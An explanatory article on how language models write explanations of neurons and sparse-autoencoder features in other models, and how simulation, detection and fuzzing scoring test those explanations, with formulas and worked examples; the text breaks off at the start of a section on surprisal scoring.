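# Simulation and detection scoring of explanations that language models write for neurons and features

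## Neurons, features and the explanations written for them

Simulation scoring and detection scoring are two automated tests of the short descriptions that one language model writes about the components inside another. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text using millions or billions of learned numbers, and nothing in the network labels what any part of it is for. In 2023, researchers in interpretability, the field that studies how such networks arrive at their outputs, began using large models to write these labels, such as "days of the week" for a single component. This soon produced far more labels than people could check, so a language model does the checking as well. It receives a label and some text and predicts where the component will be active. The label's score depends on how well those predictions match the component's actual activity.

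The subject model is the model under study, and a unit is one of its neurons or features. The explainer is the model that writes a description of a unit, called an explanation. The scorer is the model that makes predictions from that explanation.

### What a neuron's activation is

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, that vector passes through a stack of layers. Within each layer, attention moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which contains the neurons, processes each position separately.

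A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each entry of the incoming vector x by a learned weight, sums the products, adds a learned constant b, and passes the total through a fixed curve σ:

activation = σ(w · x + b)

The result is a single number, the neuron's activation on that token. The curve in GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019, leaves large positive totals almost unchanged and reduces strongly negative ones to nearly zero. A neuron has a separate activation for every token, so a passage of 64 tokens yields 64 numbers. A neuron "fires" on a token when its activation there is high. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (2023) shows a neuron in the fifth layer of GPT-2 that is active on citations, such as a reference to the Testament of Moses by chapter and verse.

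The neuron then multiplies another set of learned weights by its activation and adds the result to the vector that later layers read. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) explains that the input weights determine which inputs activate a neuron and the output weights its effects downstream. Simulation and detection scoring deal only with what activates a neuron.

### Why single neurons are hard to describe

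A neuron that fired on exactly one kind of thing would be easy to label. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls such a neuron monosemantic, and one that fires on several unrelated things polysemantic. Polysemantic neurons are common. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes one in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text, a mix that seems hard to cover with a short phrase.

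To find out how common this is, Gurnee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect more than 100 properties of text from the activations of only a few neurons at a time. They studied seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In early layers they found many neurons that fire on large collections of unrelated word sequences. In middle layers they found neurons that seemed dedicated to one property, such as whether the text is Python code, though they cautioned that their methods could not prove a neuron monosemantic.

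Polysemanticity is usually explained by superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) worked out in small artificial networks. A layer with d neurons has room for only d directions at right angles to one another, but a network can represent more than d properties by giving each its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. The overlap causes interference, because the presence of one property slightly activates the directions of others. If every property is rare, two of them seldom occur together, so the interference does little harm. Each neuron then takes part in many directions and looks polysemantic when examined alone. Superposition is a well-supported hypothesis about the cause of polysemanticity, which can itself be observed directly.

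### How a sparse autoencoder yields features

If properties lie along directions, one can search for the directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that does this. Researchers record a large number of activation vectors from one place in the subject model and train the SAE to rebuild each vector out of a few components. In the version that Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, trained, a vector x goes through two steps:

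c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

M is a learned matrix, usually with more rows than x has entries, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each row of M is a direction, each entry of c measures how much of that direction is present, and x̂ is the rebuilt vector. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second, a constant α times the sum of the entries of c, drives most entries to exactly zero. Each entry of c, together with its direction, is a feature. Many later SAEs learn separate matrices for encoding and decoding, and some enforce sparsity by keeping only the k largest entries.

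A feature has an activation on every token, as a neuron does, so researchers can explain and test it in the same way. Unlike a neuron, a feature is nearly always off. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025) studied SAEs in which fewer than 60 features are active at once, including one SAE with 131,000 features. When the researchers ran ten million tokens through Google's Gemma 2 9B, about 30 percent of that SAE's features in a typical layer were active no more than 200 times, and 15 percent were never active, which left an explainer no activations to work from.

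Much of the evidence that features are easier to describe than neurons comes from automated scores. Cunningham et al. and Paulo et al. both report higher scores for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features than for neurons. If these scores are misleading, part of the argument for SAEs fails.

### Why researchers automated the labelling

People used to inspect neurons by hand, which OpenAI said does not scale when it announced its automated method in May 2023. GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, has 48 layers, with 6,400 neurons in each according to *Neuropsychology of AI* (2024), for a total of 307,200. At five minutes a neuron, one person working full time would need almost 13 years to inspect them all. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write an explanation for every one of these neurons.

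Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) greatly increased the number of explanations needed, since one model can have an SAE at every layer and each can hold hundreds of thousands of features. When the research group EleutherAI compared explainers in July 2024, its language models explained 350 features and its human explained 35. The group estimated that running 1.5 million GPT-2 features through its own pipeline would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, compared with roughly $200,000 for earlier methods.

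### The pipeline, followed on one feature

Paulo and colleagues illustrate their pipeline with a feature related to going back. They run a broad body of text through the subject model and record the feature's activation on every token. The feature stays at zero on most passages, including one about frozen pizzas. It activates on a few, including passages that contain "will contractively return", "a return of responsibility", "want to quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat".

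Next, the explainer receives activating passages and writes a sentence about what they share. For this feature, it described prepositions and verbs "denoting directional movement or change", often a return, reversal or shift. That is a fair summary, though wordier and less precise than "going back".

An explanation depends a good deal on which passages the explainer sees. Bills and colleagues chose the five excerpts containing a neuron's highest activations and listed the activation next to each token, according to *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations* (2023). Paulo and colleagues show the explainer forty passages of 32 tokens, with delimiters around the active tokens and the activation strengths given afterwards. They found that explanations written from only the most strongly activating passages tend to be concise and specific but fail on weaker activations,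 while passages from across the whole activation range sometimes lead to explanations too broad to mean much.

The scorer then gets the explanation and a new set of passages, five in the illustration. It answers yes to "We needed to go back-to", "The term 'regression' was" and "game species were driven", and no to a fragment about a baritone and another about students entering something. The score is the agreement between these answers and the recorded activations. In simulation, the scorer predicts a number for every token. In detection, it gives a yes or no for a whole passage, and in fuzzing it judges whether the right tokens have been marked.

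An explanation must be tested on new passages because it can fit chance patterns in the text it was written from. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) draws its explanation and evaluation passages from separate sets of articles, about 500,000 tokens each, and has a Qwen model and a Mistral model each test the explanations the other wrote. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) runs a smaller test, in which the same model, GPT-4o-mini, writes each explanation and then classifies 20 held-out passages per neuron, ten where the neuron is active and ten where it is silent. With 20 passages, one wrong answer changes a neuron's score by five percentage points, which matters little for an average over 100 neurons but a lot for the score of a single neuron.

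The explanations vary in quality. Cunningham and colleagues list the first five features of one SAE, rather than a hand-picked set. The explanation "legal terms and court case references" got a simulation score, which is a correlation with a maximum of 1, of 0.19. "Actions performed by a subject or object" got −0.11, which is worse than chance. The highest score, 0.57, was for a feature active on the number 5 and, more weakly, on personal names and some nouns, which hardly sounds like one concept.

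### Recall, precision, balanced accuracy and AUROC

Whenever the scorer's answer is yes or no, four counts summarise the result. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) supplies a compact set, from a check in which five medical experts played the scorer's part. They read descriptions of SAE features from a medical search system and rated, on a four-point scale, whether a given passage would activate the feature. There were 15 activating and 15 non-activating passages, and the experts' pooled ratings gave these results:

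| | Predicted active | Predicted inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 12 (true positives) | 3 (false negatives) |
| Unit inactive | 0 (false positives) | 15 (true negatives) |

Recall, the share of activating examples that the explanation covers, is 12 of 15, or 0.80. Precision, the share of covered examples that activate the unit, is 12 of 12, or 1.00. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on activating examples (12 of 15) and non-activating examples (15 of 15), is 0.90.

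AUROC uses the graded ratings instead of a yes or no. It is the fraction of pairs of one activating and one non-activating passage in which the activating passage has the higher rating, with a tie counting as half. The experts reached 0.92, or about 207 of the 225 pairs here. A scorer that rated every passage the same would get 0.5 on both AUROC and balanced accuracy, the chance level for each. The experts' figures give too favorable a picture of explanations in general, because the features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores.

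Precision is low when an explanation is too broad, and recall is low when it is too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word stop" covers every activating passage but also many others, so it has high recall and low precision. "Stop after don't" covers only activating passages but misses the cases with "won't", so it has high precision and low recall. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) point out in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* that some papers treat the unit as the predictor and the concept as the truth, which swaps recall and precision.

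### What an explanation claims

An explanation is tested as a claim about which inputs activate a neuron. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) defines this claim formally. An explanation E picks out a set of strings, and E explains neuron a if a(q) > 0 for every test input q in that set and for no other test input. GPT-4 had explained one GPT-2 XL neuron as "days of the week". Huang and colleagues found it active in a sentence about a music class on Wednesday, as the explanation predicts. But it was inactive on "Thursday" in another sentence, which lowers the explanation's precision, and active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, which lowers its recall. Oikarinen and colleagues state the claim in a graded form, in which an explanation should approximate the whole function from input to activation,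 including how strong the activation is.

Testing either version requires deciding what the words cover and what counts as active. Huang and colleagues note that English speakers do not agree on whether "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000. For an SAE feature, zero is a natural threshold for activity. The smooth activation function of a GPT-2 neuron seldom gives exactly zero, so Oikarinen and colleagues count only a top fraction of activations, for example the highest 5 percent. The result may also not hold for text outside the test. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, Bolukbasi and colleagues found in 2021 that neurons which looked interpretable on one dataset seemed to do something quite different on another.

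Simulation, detection and fuzzing scores don't measure what a unit does to the model's output. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops, which might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter or might add one to a count of sentences. "Full stops" would be an equally accurate explanation either way and would earn the same score. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the path from activation to output as a separate function that may need its own explanation. To test a claim about that function, researchers have to change the activation while the model runs and observe the effect on the output, which none of these scoring methods does.

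## How simulation scoring works

Simulation scoring tests an explanation by using it to predict how strongly a unit activates on each token. Bills and colleagues introduced the method for the neurons of GPT-2 XL, with GPT-4 as both explainer and scorer. They called the scorer the simulator because it stands in for the neuron, using only the explanation and the text. According to the paper's credits, William Saunders devised the simulation and scoring, and Nick Cammarata had the idea of using GPT-4 to explain neurons.

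### What the explainer sees

Bills and colleagues ran 50,000 passages through GPT-2 XL and used the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly to explain it, according to *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht's (2024) course notes on the paper. Strongly activating passages had proved more useful to the explainer than random ones.

The explainer sees five text excerpts at a time, with one token per line and a tab between each token and its activation. The activations are scaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, where 10 is the neuron's maximum. If a neuron's highest activation is 6.2, an activation of 3.1 appears as 5.

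This layout splits the text into fragments, which seems to make the explainer's job harder. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, a report from the research lab Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) replaced the numbers with braces around the most active tokens. GPT-4o-mini's explanations then got higher simulation scores, both with a simulator Transluce had trained and with one that followed OpenAI's method. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing neurons and features, still uses the older layout in its *oai_token-act-pair* explanation type, which adapts OpenAI's original prompts for newer models.

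### What the simulator sees

The simulator gets a new prompt without any of the unit's real activations. The opening instructions explain that each neuron responds to some particular thing in a short document, and that activations run from 0 to 10 but are mostly 0. Several worked examples follow, each with the explanation of another neuron and that neuron's activations on some text. The explanation under test comes next, followed by the test passage, again one token per line, with the word "unknown" in place of each activation.

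The worked examples also have "unknown" on their opening lines, but switch to real numbers at some point in the passage. The rest of the method depends on this switch, because a model that had only seen "unknown" after a tab would predict nothing else there. With these examples, the model gives some probability to a number on any line.

### How probabilities become a predicted activation

At every position in a text, a language model computes a probability for each token that could come next. After each tab in the test passage, the next token is "unknown", but the model has also assigned some probability to "0", "1" and so on up to "10". Bills and colleagues took those eleven probabilities, ignored all other tokens, and used the weighted average of the numbers as the prediction:

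prediction = Σ k · P(k) / Σ P(k), summed over k = 0, 1, …, 10

Suppose the model gives "unknown" a probability of 97 percent, "0" 2 percent and "8" 1 percent. Excluding "unknown" leaves 0 with a weight of two thirds and 8 with a weight of one third, so the prediction is their weighted average, about 2.7. Taking the most likely number instead would give 0. Because most activations are 0, the most likely number would be 0 on many tokens where the explanation makes some activity plausible. The average keeps that information.

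The read-out has some practical weaknesses. The subject model and the simulator may split text into tokens differently, so the two lists have to be matched. When a line break inside a GPT-2 token merges with the layout around it, the procedure enters a prediction of 0. It also uses only the 15 most likely tokens at each position, so a number that ranks lower is left out of the average.

When a smaller model is the simulator, its most likely tokens at a position may not include any number. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, gave OpenAI's prompt to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and requested the 20 most likely tokens at each position. In a trial run, 21 of 100 passages had at least one position with no number among those 20. Requesting 100 tokens instead reduced the failures to 88 of 11,590 passages. Chen dropped those passages because filling the gaps with zeros would have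 penalized the explanation for the simulator's failure.

### Which passages go into the test

Bills and colleagues reported scores on passages drawn at random from ordinary text, and also on a mix that concentrates on the strongest activations. Atkinson and Feucht give two reasons for the second test. First, most neurons activate rarely, so a small random sample may contain hardly any activity to predict. Second, a polysemantic neuron may have no adequate short explanation, and this test gives some idea of how the method would do on units that had one meaning each.

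Top-and-random sampling combines the passages that activate a neuron most strongly with random ones. In the files of OpenAI's published data that Chen examined, each neuron has ten test passages, with the five that activate it most strongly listed before the random ones. GPT-4 never saw this order, but a rule that doesn't use the explanation can exploit it. The predictions for all ten passages go into one score.

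Later researchers have also mixed selected passages with random ones, but in different proportions. Choi and colleagues use the 20 passages with the strongest activations and five random ones. They include the random passages to penalise broad descriptions, since a precise one should lead the simulator to predict high activations on the strongest passages and low activations on the random ones. Chen uses 64-token windows of web text, five around points where the feature is active at any strength and five chosen at random. A score depends on the mix as well as the explanation, so scores from different mixes are not directly comparable.

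Paulo and colleagues describe top-and-random sampling as a way to reduce variance with little compute. Simulating hundreds of passages per feature would take a lot of compute, and a sample of ten or 25 that always includes strong activations gives a steadier score than a random sample of the same size. They accept that this biases the score.

Choi and colleagues divide their text into three equal parts so that they can test explanations on new passages. They write explanations from the first part, choose among the candidates with the second, and keep the third for a final check. For 100 random neurons, the scores on the second and third parts differed by 0.04 on average, so picking the best of many candidates inflated the scores only slightly.

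### The correlation

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between true and predicted activations. Write a for the true activation on a token and p for the predicted one, with ā and p̄ for their averages over all tokens in all test passages. Then

r = Σ (a − ā)(p − p̄) / √[ Σ (a − ā)² · Σ (p − p̄)² ]

where every sum runs over all tokens in all passages. The score lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when the predictions tend to be above their average on the tokens where the activations are above theirs. Chen applied this formula to GPT-4's stored predictions for 400 neurons and reproduced OpenAI's published scores almost exactly, with differences no larger than 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. Of the 18 metrics that Oikarinen and colleagues examined, the Pearson correlation is one of five that passed both of their sanity tests.

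An invented example illustrates the formula. A unit responds to Canadian cities, more strongly to Toronto than to Ottawa, and the test passage is six tokens from a timetable. Each row below the true activations shows what a simulator might predict from one explanation.

| Explanation | Stops | : | Toronto | Boston | Ottawa | . | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (true activations) | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 0 | |
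| "Toronto" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.97 |
| "Canadian cities" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.81 |
| "cities" | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0.57 |
| "Ottawa" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.05 |

For "Toronto", the true activations and the predictions both average 10/6 (about 1.67). The squared deviations add up to 51.33 for the true activations and 83.33 for the predictions, and the products of the deviations add up to 63.33. The score is 63.33 / √(51.33 × 83.33), or 0.97. For "cities", the predictions average 5, their squared deviations add up to 150, and the products add up to 50. The score is 50 / √(51.33 × 150), or 0.57.

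The best description of the unit, "Canadian cities", comes second in the table. The score multiplies and squares the deviations, so the strong activation on Toronto counts for far more than the weak one on Ottawa, and overrating Ottawa lowers the score more than missing it. A simulator that predicted 10 for Toronto and 2.5 for Ottawa would score a perfect 1, but the description "Canadian cities" doesn't indicate that Ottawa activates the unit less.

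Paulo and colleagues argue that strength is secondary for features because they are so rarely active. A predictor that gave a feature's average strength when it was active, and zero otherwise, could capture most of the variance. In the timetable, that predictor would give 5 for both Toronto and Ottawa. It would score 0.81 and account for 65 percent of the variance, because the square of the correlation is the share of variance that the best straight-line fit accounts for. A score of 0.8 likewise corresponds to 64 percent. OpenAI says that, according to GPT-4, explanations scoring at least 0.8 account for most of a neuron's top-activating behaviour.

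Pooling the tokens gives a different result from scoring each passage and averaging. On a passage where the unit never activates, the correlation is undefined because the true activations have no variance, but the pooled score still includes the predictions on that passage. Adding a second passage of six tokens on which the unit never activates lowers the score for the explanation "cities" from 0.57 to 0.53 if the passage mentions Chicago, and raises it to 0.65 if the passage mentions no city. This increase partly explains why broad explanations can do well on this test.

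### Rescaling, shifting and calibration

Multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number, or adding the same number to all of them, leaves the score unchanged. Replace each prediction p with αp + β. The average becomes αp̄ + β, so each deviation becomes

(αp + β) − (αp̄ + β) = α(p − p̄)

and β has gone. The top of the fraction is now α times what it was. The bottom contains the square root of the squared deviations, so it grows by the size of α, and the two cancel when α is positive. When α is negative they cancel except for a minus sign, and the score changes sign.

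In the timetable example, halving the predictions for "Toronto" and adding 3 gives 3, 3, 8, 3, 3, 3. The simulator now predicts activity on a colon and a full stop, but it still scores 0.97. Nonlinear changes to the predictions can change the score, even when they keep the predictions in the same order. In Chen's example, the true activations and the predictions are both 0, 1, 2, so the correlation is 1. Squaring the predictions to 0, 1, 4 lowers it to about 0.96.

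OpenAI's pipeline includes a calibration step, which uses a fitted straight line to convert predictions from the 0-to-10 scale to the neuron's own units. As Chen points out, this cannot change the score as long as the line slopes upwards. (A downward slope would turn a score of −0.11 into 0.11.) So a simulator needs no information about how large a unit's activations are. Consistently understating or exaggerating them does not affect the score, but exaggerating them only in some passages would, because the same line has to fit every token.

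Calibration does matter for any measure that depends on the size of the errors, such as 1 minus the average absolute error divided by the average absolute activation. The predictions 0, 0, 10, 0, 0, 0 score 0.6 on this measure, because the errors add up to 4 and the activations to 10. The shifted version 3, 3, 8, 3, 3, 3 scores −0.3, which is worse than predicting zero everywhere. The best-fitting straight line turns either set into 0.4, 0.4, 8, 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, which scores 0.68. Calibration is also necessary when researchers replace the real activations in the running network with the predicted ones. Atkinson and Feucht call that test the gold standard of the paper by Bills and colleagues, who mostly used the correlation because it took much less compute and seemed a reasonable proxy.

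### All at once or token by token

The method described so far is the all-at-once method. The whole passage goes into one prompt, the simulator generates no text, and the predictions come from the probabilities at the "unknown" positions. A language model processes text from left to right, so each prediction depends only on the text up to that token, as does the activation of the neuron being simulated.

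Token-by-token simulation uses a separate prompt for every prediction. The prompt contains the explanation and the text up to and including one token, then repeats that token and leaves a space for its activation. The simulator generates a single token, and the prediction is again the weighted average over the numbers 0 to 10. This lets the simulator process normal prose, without a tab and an "unknown" after every word, but ten passages of 64 tokens take 640 requests instead of ten.

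Token-by-token simulation requires the company that runs the model to provide the probabilities of a token that the model generates, while the all-at-once method requires the probabilities at positions inside the prompt. Access to probabilities was already a problem in 2024, when Choi and colleagues noted that they could not use most proprietary models as simulators without it.

A third version doesn't use probabilities. The simulator copies the passage and writes a number from 0 to 10 after each token. This works with any chat model, but it needs a long output, and each number can depend on the earlier ones. The predictions are also cruder, because the model gives only one number per token. If it miscopies the passage, the procedure sets every prediction for that passage to zero, so a copying error can lower an explanation's score.

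### Fine-tuned and later simulators

Choi and colleagues wanted to explain all 458,752 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, writing many candidate explanations for each and keeping the best. Even the all-at-once method was too slow, because a model has to be large to simulate well from instructions alone, and the tabs and "unknown" entries lengthen the prompt. So they fine-tuned a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which means they trained it further, specifically for simulation. The input is the explanation followed by the passage as plain text. At each token of the passage, the model predicts an activation from 0 to 10 instead of the next word.

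Training such a simulator requires accurate explanations paired with real activations, and accurate explanations are expensive to write by hand. Choi and colleagues got round this in two stages:

1. They took about 2,100 neurons, had an explainer write several candidate explanations for each, and trained a simulator on candidates picked at random, whether or not they were any good.
2. They used this simulator to find the best candidate for each of another 2,000 neurons, and trained a second simulator on those.

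The second simulator then scored 50 candidate explanations for each neuron in the network, 25 for its positive activations and 25 for its negative ones (in Llama, both can be large). For one neuron that responds to the letters "ab" inside words in several languages, an explanation that listed word fragments such as "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86, while one about technical information or official documentation scored 0.01. Simulating all the neurons cost $5,174 in computing time, or about one cent per neuron, compared with $15,951 for writing the explanations.

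The fine-tuned simulator also gives much higher scores. On 100 neurons, the same automated explanations averaged 0.61 with it and 0.38 with the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which simulated using OpenAI's prompt. Choi and colleagues note that some of this gap could arise because the simulator trained on explanations from a similar explainer and may have learned links between wording and activation that a human reader would not see. But scores for explanations written by a human expert rose almost as much, from 0.34 to 0.55, which suggests that most of the gap has another cause. The simulator may be better at the task, or it may have learned which tokens tend to activate neurons regardless of the explanation.

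A simulator can get most of its score without using explanations. In 2026, Chen trained a sentence encoder with 22.7 million parameters to predict, from an explanation and a short passage, which tokens activate a feature of GPT-2 small. Its average score was 0.526 on 100 features it had not trained on, and the same encoder kept most of that score when Chen trained it without explanations.

Chen also used Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each answer in a declared list instead of generating text. Chen asked Jev a question about each token with ten possible answers, from "nothing to do with the description" to the strongest possible instance of it, and the prediction is the average level, weighted by probability. Jev allows at most ten levels, so the scale runs from 0 to 9. Changing the range doesn't affect the correlation, but having ten answers instead of eleven might.

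On 400 GPT-2 XL neurons, with GPT-4's explanations and OpenAI's test passages, Jev averaged 0.197. GPT-4's published simulations averaged 0.160, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with OpenAI's prompt averaged 0.125. Jev reads the whole passage, while GPT-4 saw only the text up to each token, but this explains little of Jev's lead. When Chen restricted Jev to the text up to each token on 100 of the neurons, its score fell only from 0.185 to 0.182. The lead disappears under a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the activations (0.074 for Jev and 0.083 for GPT-4). Jev's maker has not disclosed what Jev was trained on, so Chen could not rule out that the training data included OpenAI's results, which have been public since 2023.

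## How detection and fuzzing scoring work

A simulator predicts a number for every token, while detection and fuzzing use yes-or-no judgments. In detection the judgment is about a whole passage, and in fuzzing it is about marked tokens. EleutherAI published both methods in July 2024, with code mostly by Caden Juang, and Paulo and colleagues developed them further.

### Why a yes or no may be enough

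Both publications treat an explanation as a classifier, a rule that sorts passages into those that activate the feature and those that don't. Paulo and colleagues argue that a yes-or-no predictor could capture most of the variance in a feature's activations because features seldom fire, with most active in less than 0.1 percent of the text. They compare the activations to a zero-inflated variable, which is often exactly zero and otherwise takes a range of positive values. Daily rainfall follows the same pattern, with many dry days and varying amounts on the others.

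How much is "most" depends on the feature. Let q be the share of tokens on which the feature is active, m its average strength on those tokens, and s the standard deviation of its strength on them. The variance over all tokens has two parts:

total variance = q(1 − q)m² + qs²

The first part comes from the difference between active and silent tokens. A perfect yes-or-no predictor, which gives m for active tokens and zero for the rest, captures all of it. The second part comes from differences in strength among the active tokens, and the predictor captures none of it. The share it captures is therefore

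(1 − q)m² / [(1 − q)m² + s²]

For the timetable unit in the simulation example, q is one third, m is 5 and s is 3, which gives the 65 percent calculated earlier. If the same unit were silent on nearly all other text, the share would rise to its limit of 25/34, or about 74 percent. This limit depends on how much the strengths vary. A very rare feature whose standard deviation is half its mean reaches 80 percent, while one whose standard deviation equals its mean reaches only 50 percent. The argument therefore works well for features that fire at a fairly even strength but is weak for features with a few very strong activations.

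Paulo and colleagues also argue that an explanation should be tested mainly on how well it identifies passages that don't activate the feature, because a feature is inactive on nearly all text. They criticise simulation scoring for concentrating on activating text. That is a little harsh, since top-and-random sampling includes random passages, though usually only about five per unit.

Scoring explanations as classifiers can change which one scores highest. In the timetable example, "Toronto" scored higher than "Canadian cities" on simulation. As a classifier, "Canadian cities" correctly labels passages about Toronto or Ottawa, while "Toronto" misses every passage that mentions only Ottawa. Classification ignores activation strength, so an explanation that correctly predicted stronger activation for Toronto than for Ottawa would get no extra credit.

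### Detection, step by step

To build a detection test, Paulo and colleagues rank a feature's activating passages by recorded activation strength and divide them into ten equal groups, or deciles. They draw ten passages from each decile, 100 in total, and add 100 random passages on which the feature does not activate.

EleutherAI's original test was smaller, with five passages from each decile and 20 non-activating ones. Because 50 of the 70 passages were activating, a scorer that always answered yes would have been right 71 percent of the time, so EleutherAI reported balanced accuracy.

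Drawing passages from every decile brings weak activations into the test. EleutherAI found these the hardest to score and suggested that they are often less related to the concept the feature mainly represents. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature that responds to "buffer" and also to "buff", "buffs" and "Buffy". An explainer that saw only the strongest passages described a buffer as something that separates or protects. When it saw passages from the whole range, its explanation also included the other words. The narrow explanation scored 0.74 on detection and the wider one 0.93. A test on the strongest passages alone would probably have missed this difference.

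The wider sample doesn't always produce the better explanation. For a feature about food and leftovers, the explainer wrote a vague sentence from it about prepositions, articles and possession, which scored 0.54 on detection. The explanation written from the strongest passages scored 0.89.

The prompt tells the scorer that it is a linguistics researcher who will see a feature of text, such as "male pronouns", and several examples. The scorer must decide which examples have the feature and return only a list of ones and zeros. In one of the worked examples that follow, the feature is words for American football positions, "specifically the tight end position", and the five passages include one about a tight end, one about month names in *The Lord of the Rings* and one about advertising on videos. The answer given is 1, 0, 0, 0, 1.

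This prompt has two minor flaws. In its worked examples, the second passage marked 1 is about tackles and a guard, while a passage about a defensive end is marked 0, although both name football positions and neither mentions a tight end. The instructions also tell the scorer to return 0 "if the tokens are mislabeled", which makes sense only for fuzzing, since a detection passage has no labelled tokens. A large model may well be unaffected by either flaw, but a scorer learns from worked examples how literally to take an explanation.

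The prompt gives the worked examples, followed by the explanation under test and five passages in shuffled order. The scorer returns five digits, so a test with 200 passages takes 40 requests. The procedure compares the digits with the recorded activations and computes the accuracy.

Paulo and colleagues describe detection as more "forgiving" than simulation, because the scorer only has to recognise the right kind of passage. Suppose a feature fires only on the full stops in legal documents. The explanation "legal text" would score very well on detection, even though it omits that the feature fires only on the full stops.

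The scorer's ones and zeros don't show how confident it was. Paulo and colleagues suggest reading the probabilities the scorer assigns to its answers, as simulation does for its predicted activations. Passages could then be ranked by the probability of a one and scored with AUROC.

### Fuzzing, step by step

In software testing, fuzzing means feeding a program faulty or random input to expose its weak points. EleutherAI borrowed the name for a test in which some items are deliberately wrong.

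In fuzzing, the scorer sees passages with double angle brackets around certain tokens. In a correct item, the brackets surround the tokens on which the feature was active. The scorer should judge an item correct only if every marked token fits the explanation. As in detection, it receives five items at a time and returns a list of ones and zeros. In the football example, the passage with "tight end" marked counts as correct, and the one with "about" and "men" marked counts as wrong.

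EleutherAI's original fuzzing test and the version that Neuronpedia now runs create incorrectly marked passages in different ways. EleutherAI drew seven activating passages from each decile, marked five of them correctly and marked the other two on tokens where the feature was silent. The number of wrong marks in each equalled the average number of marked tokens across all the examples. Every passage activated the feature, so correctly and incorrectly marked passages differed only in the position of the marks.

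Neuronpedia takes its wrong items from passages that do not activate the feature, and marks random tokens in them in the same proportion as in the activating passages. This makes the test easier, because a scorer can reject a wrong item whose passage is unrelated to the explanation without considering which tokens are marked.

In the harder version, fuzzing and detection largely agreed on correctly marked passages, but the scorer, Llama 3 70B, failed almost completely on wrongly marked ones. EleutherAI suspected that the task was too difficult for the model and found this worrying, since the wrong marks were random and should have been easy to spot. A scorer that accepts nearly everything scores close to 0.5 on balanced accuracy, whatever the explanation. EleutherAI proposed making wrong items more carefully, for example by replacing an activating word with a synonym that doesn't activate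 the feature.

Paulo and colleagues consider fuzzing the closest of their tests to simulation. When a feature is silent on almost every token, simulating it mostly means finding the few tokens where it fires. Fuzzing is still easier, because the candidate tokens are already marked and the scorer only has to accept or reject them. One feature in an early layer of Gemma 2 9B had the explanation "URLs or hyperlinks containing query parameters" (the part of a web address that carries search terms or settings), which scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. The fuzzing scorer was shown either a marked link or marked text that was most likely not a link. The simulator had to predict which pieces of the link the feature responds to, and the explanation did not specify them.

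### One feature through both tests

Another feature from the same layer shows how an explanation can pass fuzzing and fail detection. The feature is active on "is needed" in a sentence that begins "This is needed because Magento", and on "is" in "For instance, this is technically correct syntax". The explainer said the feature activates on verbs that "link a subject to additional information", often in a formal or descriptive tone.

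In fuzzing, the scorer gets the second sentence with brackets around "is". That word is a linking verb, which matches the explanation, so the scorer correctly accepts the item. In a wrong item, the brackets are around random tokens, few of which are linking verbs, so the scorer can usually reject it. The explanation scores 0.9.

In detection, the scorer sees the same sentence without brackets and decides whether it fits the explanation. Almost any English passage contains a linking verb, so the description of the token doesn't help, and the scorer has only the remark about tone to go on. It judged both activating sentences inactive and two non-activating passages active, one arguing that paying to prevent larger problems "is better in the long run" and one about a neuroscientist's praise for some research. The detection score is 0.43.

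That score is slightly worse than guessing. On a test of 200 passages it would mean about 86 right answers, and coin flipping would do that badly about 3 percent of the time, so the score is best read as chance. Paulo and colleagues conclude that the explanation is specific enough about the tokens but too vague about the context. In both quoted sentences the verb follows the word "this", which the explanation doesn't mention. If that is the real pattern, a few more words would have improved the explanation.

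A high detection score with a low fuzzing score suggests that an explanation identifies the subject matter but points to the wrong words within it. Both publications recommend running the two tests together for this reason.

### Surprisal and embedding scoring

Paulo and colleagues introduced two further tests in which the scorer gives no answer. Both give each passage a graded score, and AUROC measures how well that score separates activating passages from non-activating ones.

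Surprisal scoring relies on a base model, which is a language model trained only to continue text and not to follow instructions. A good explanation should make an activating passage easier for such a model to predict. For a passage x and an explanation z, the test computes

information value = log p(x | z) − log p(x | z̃)

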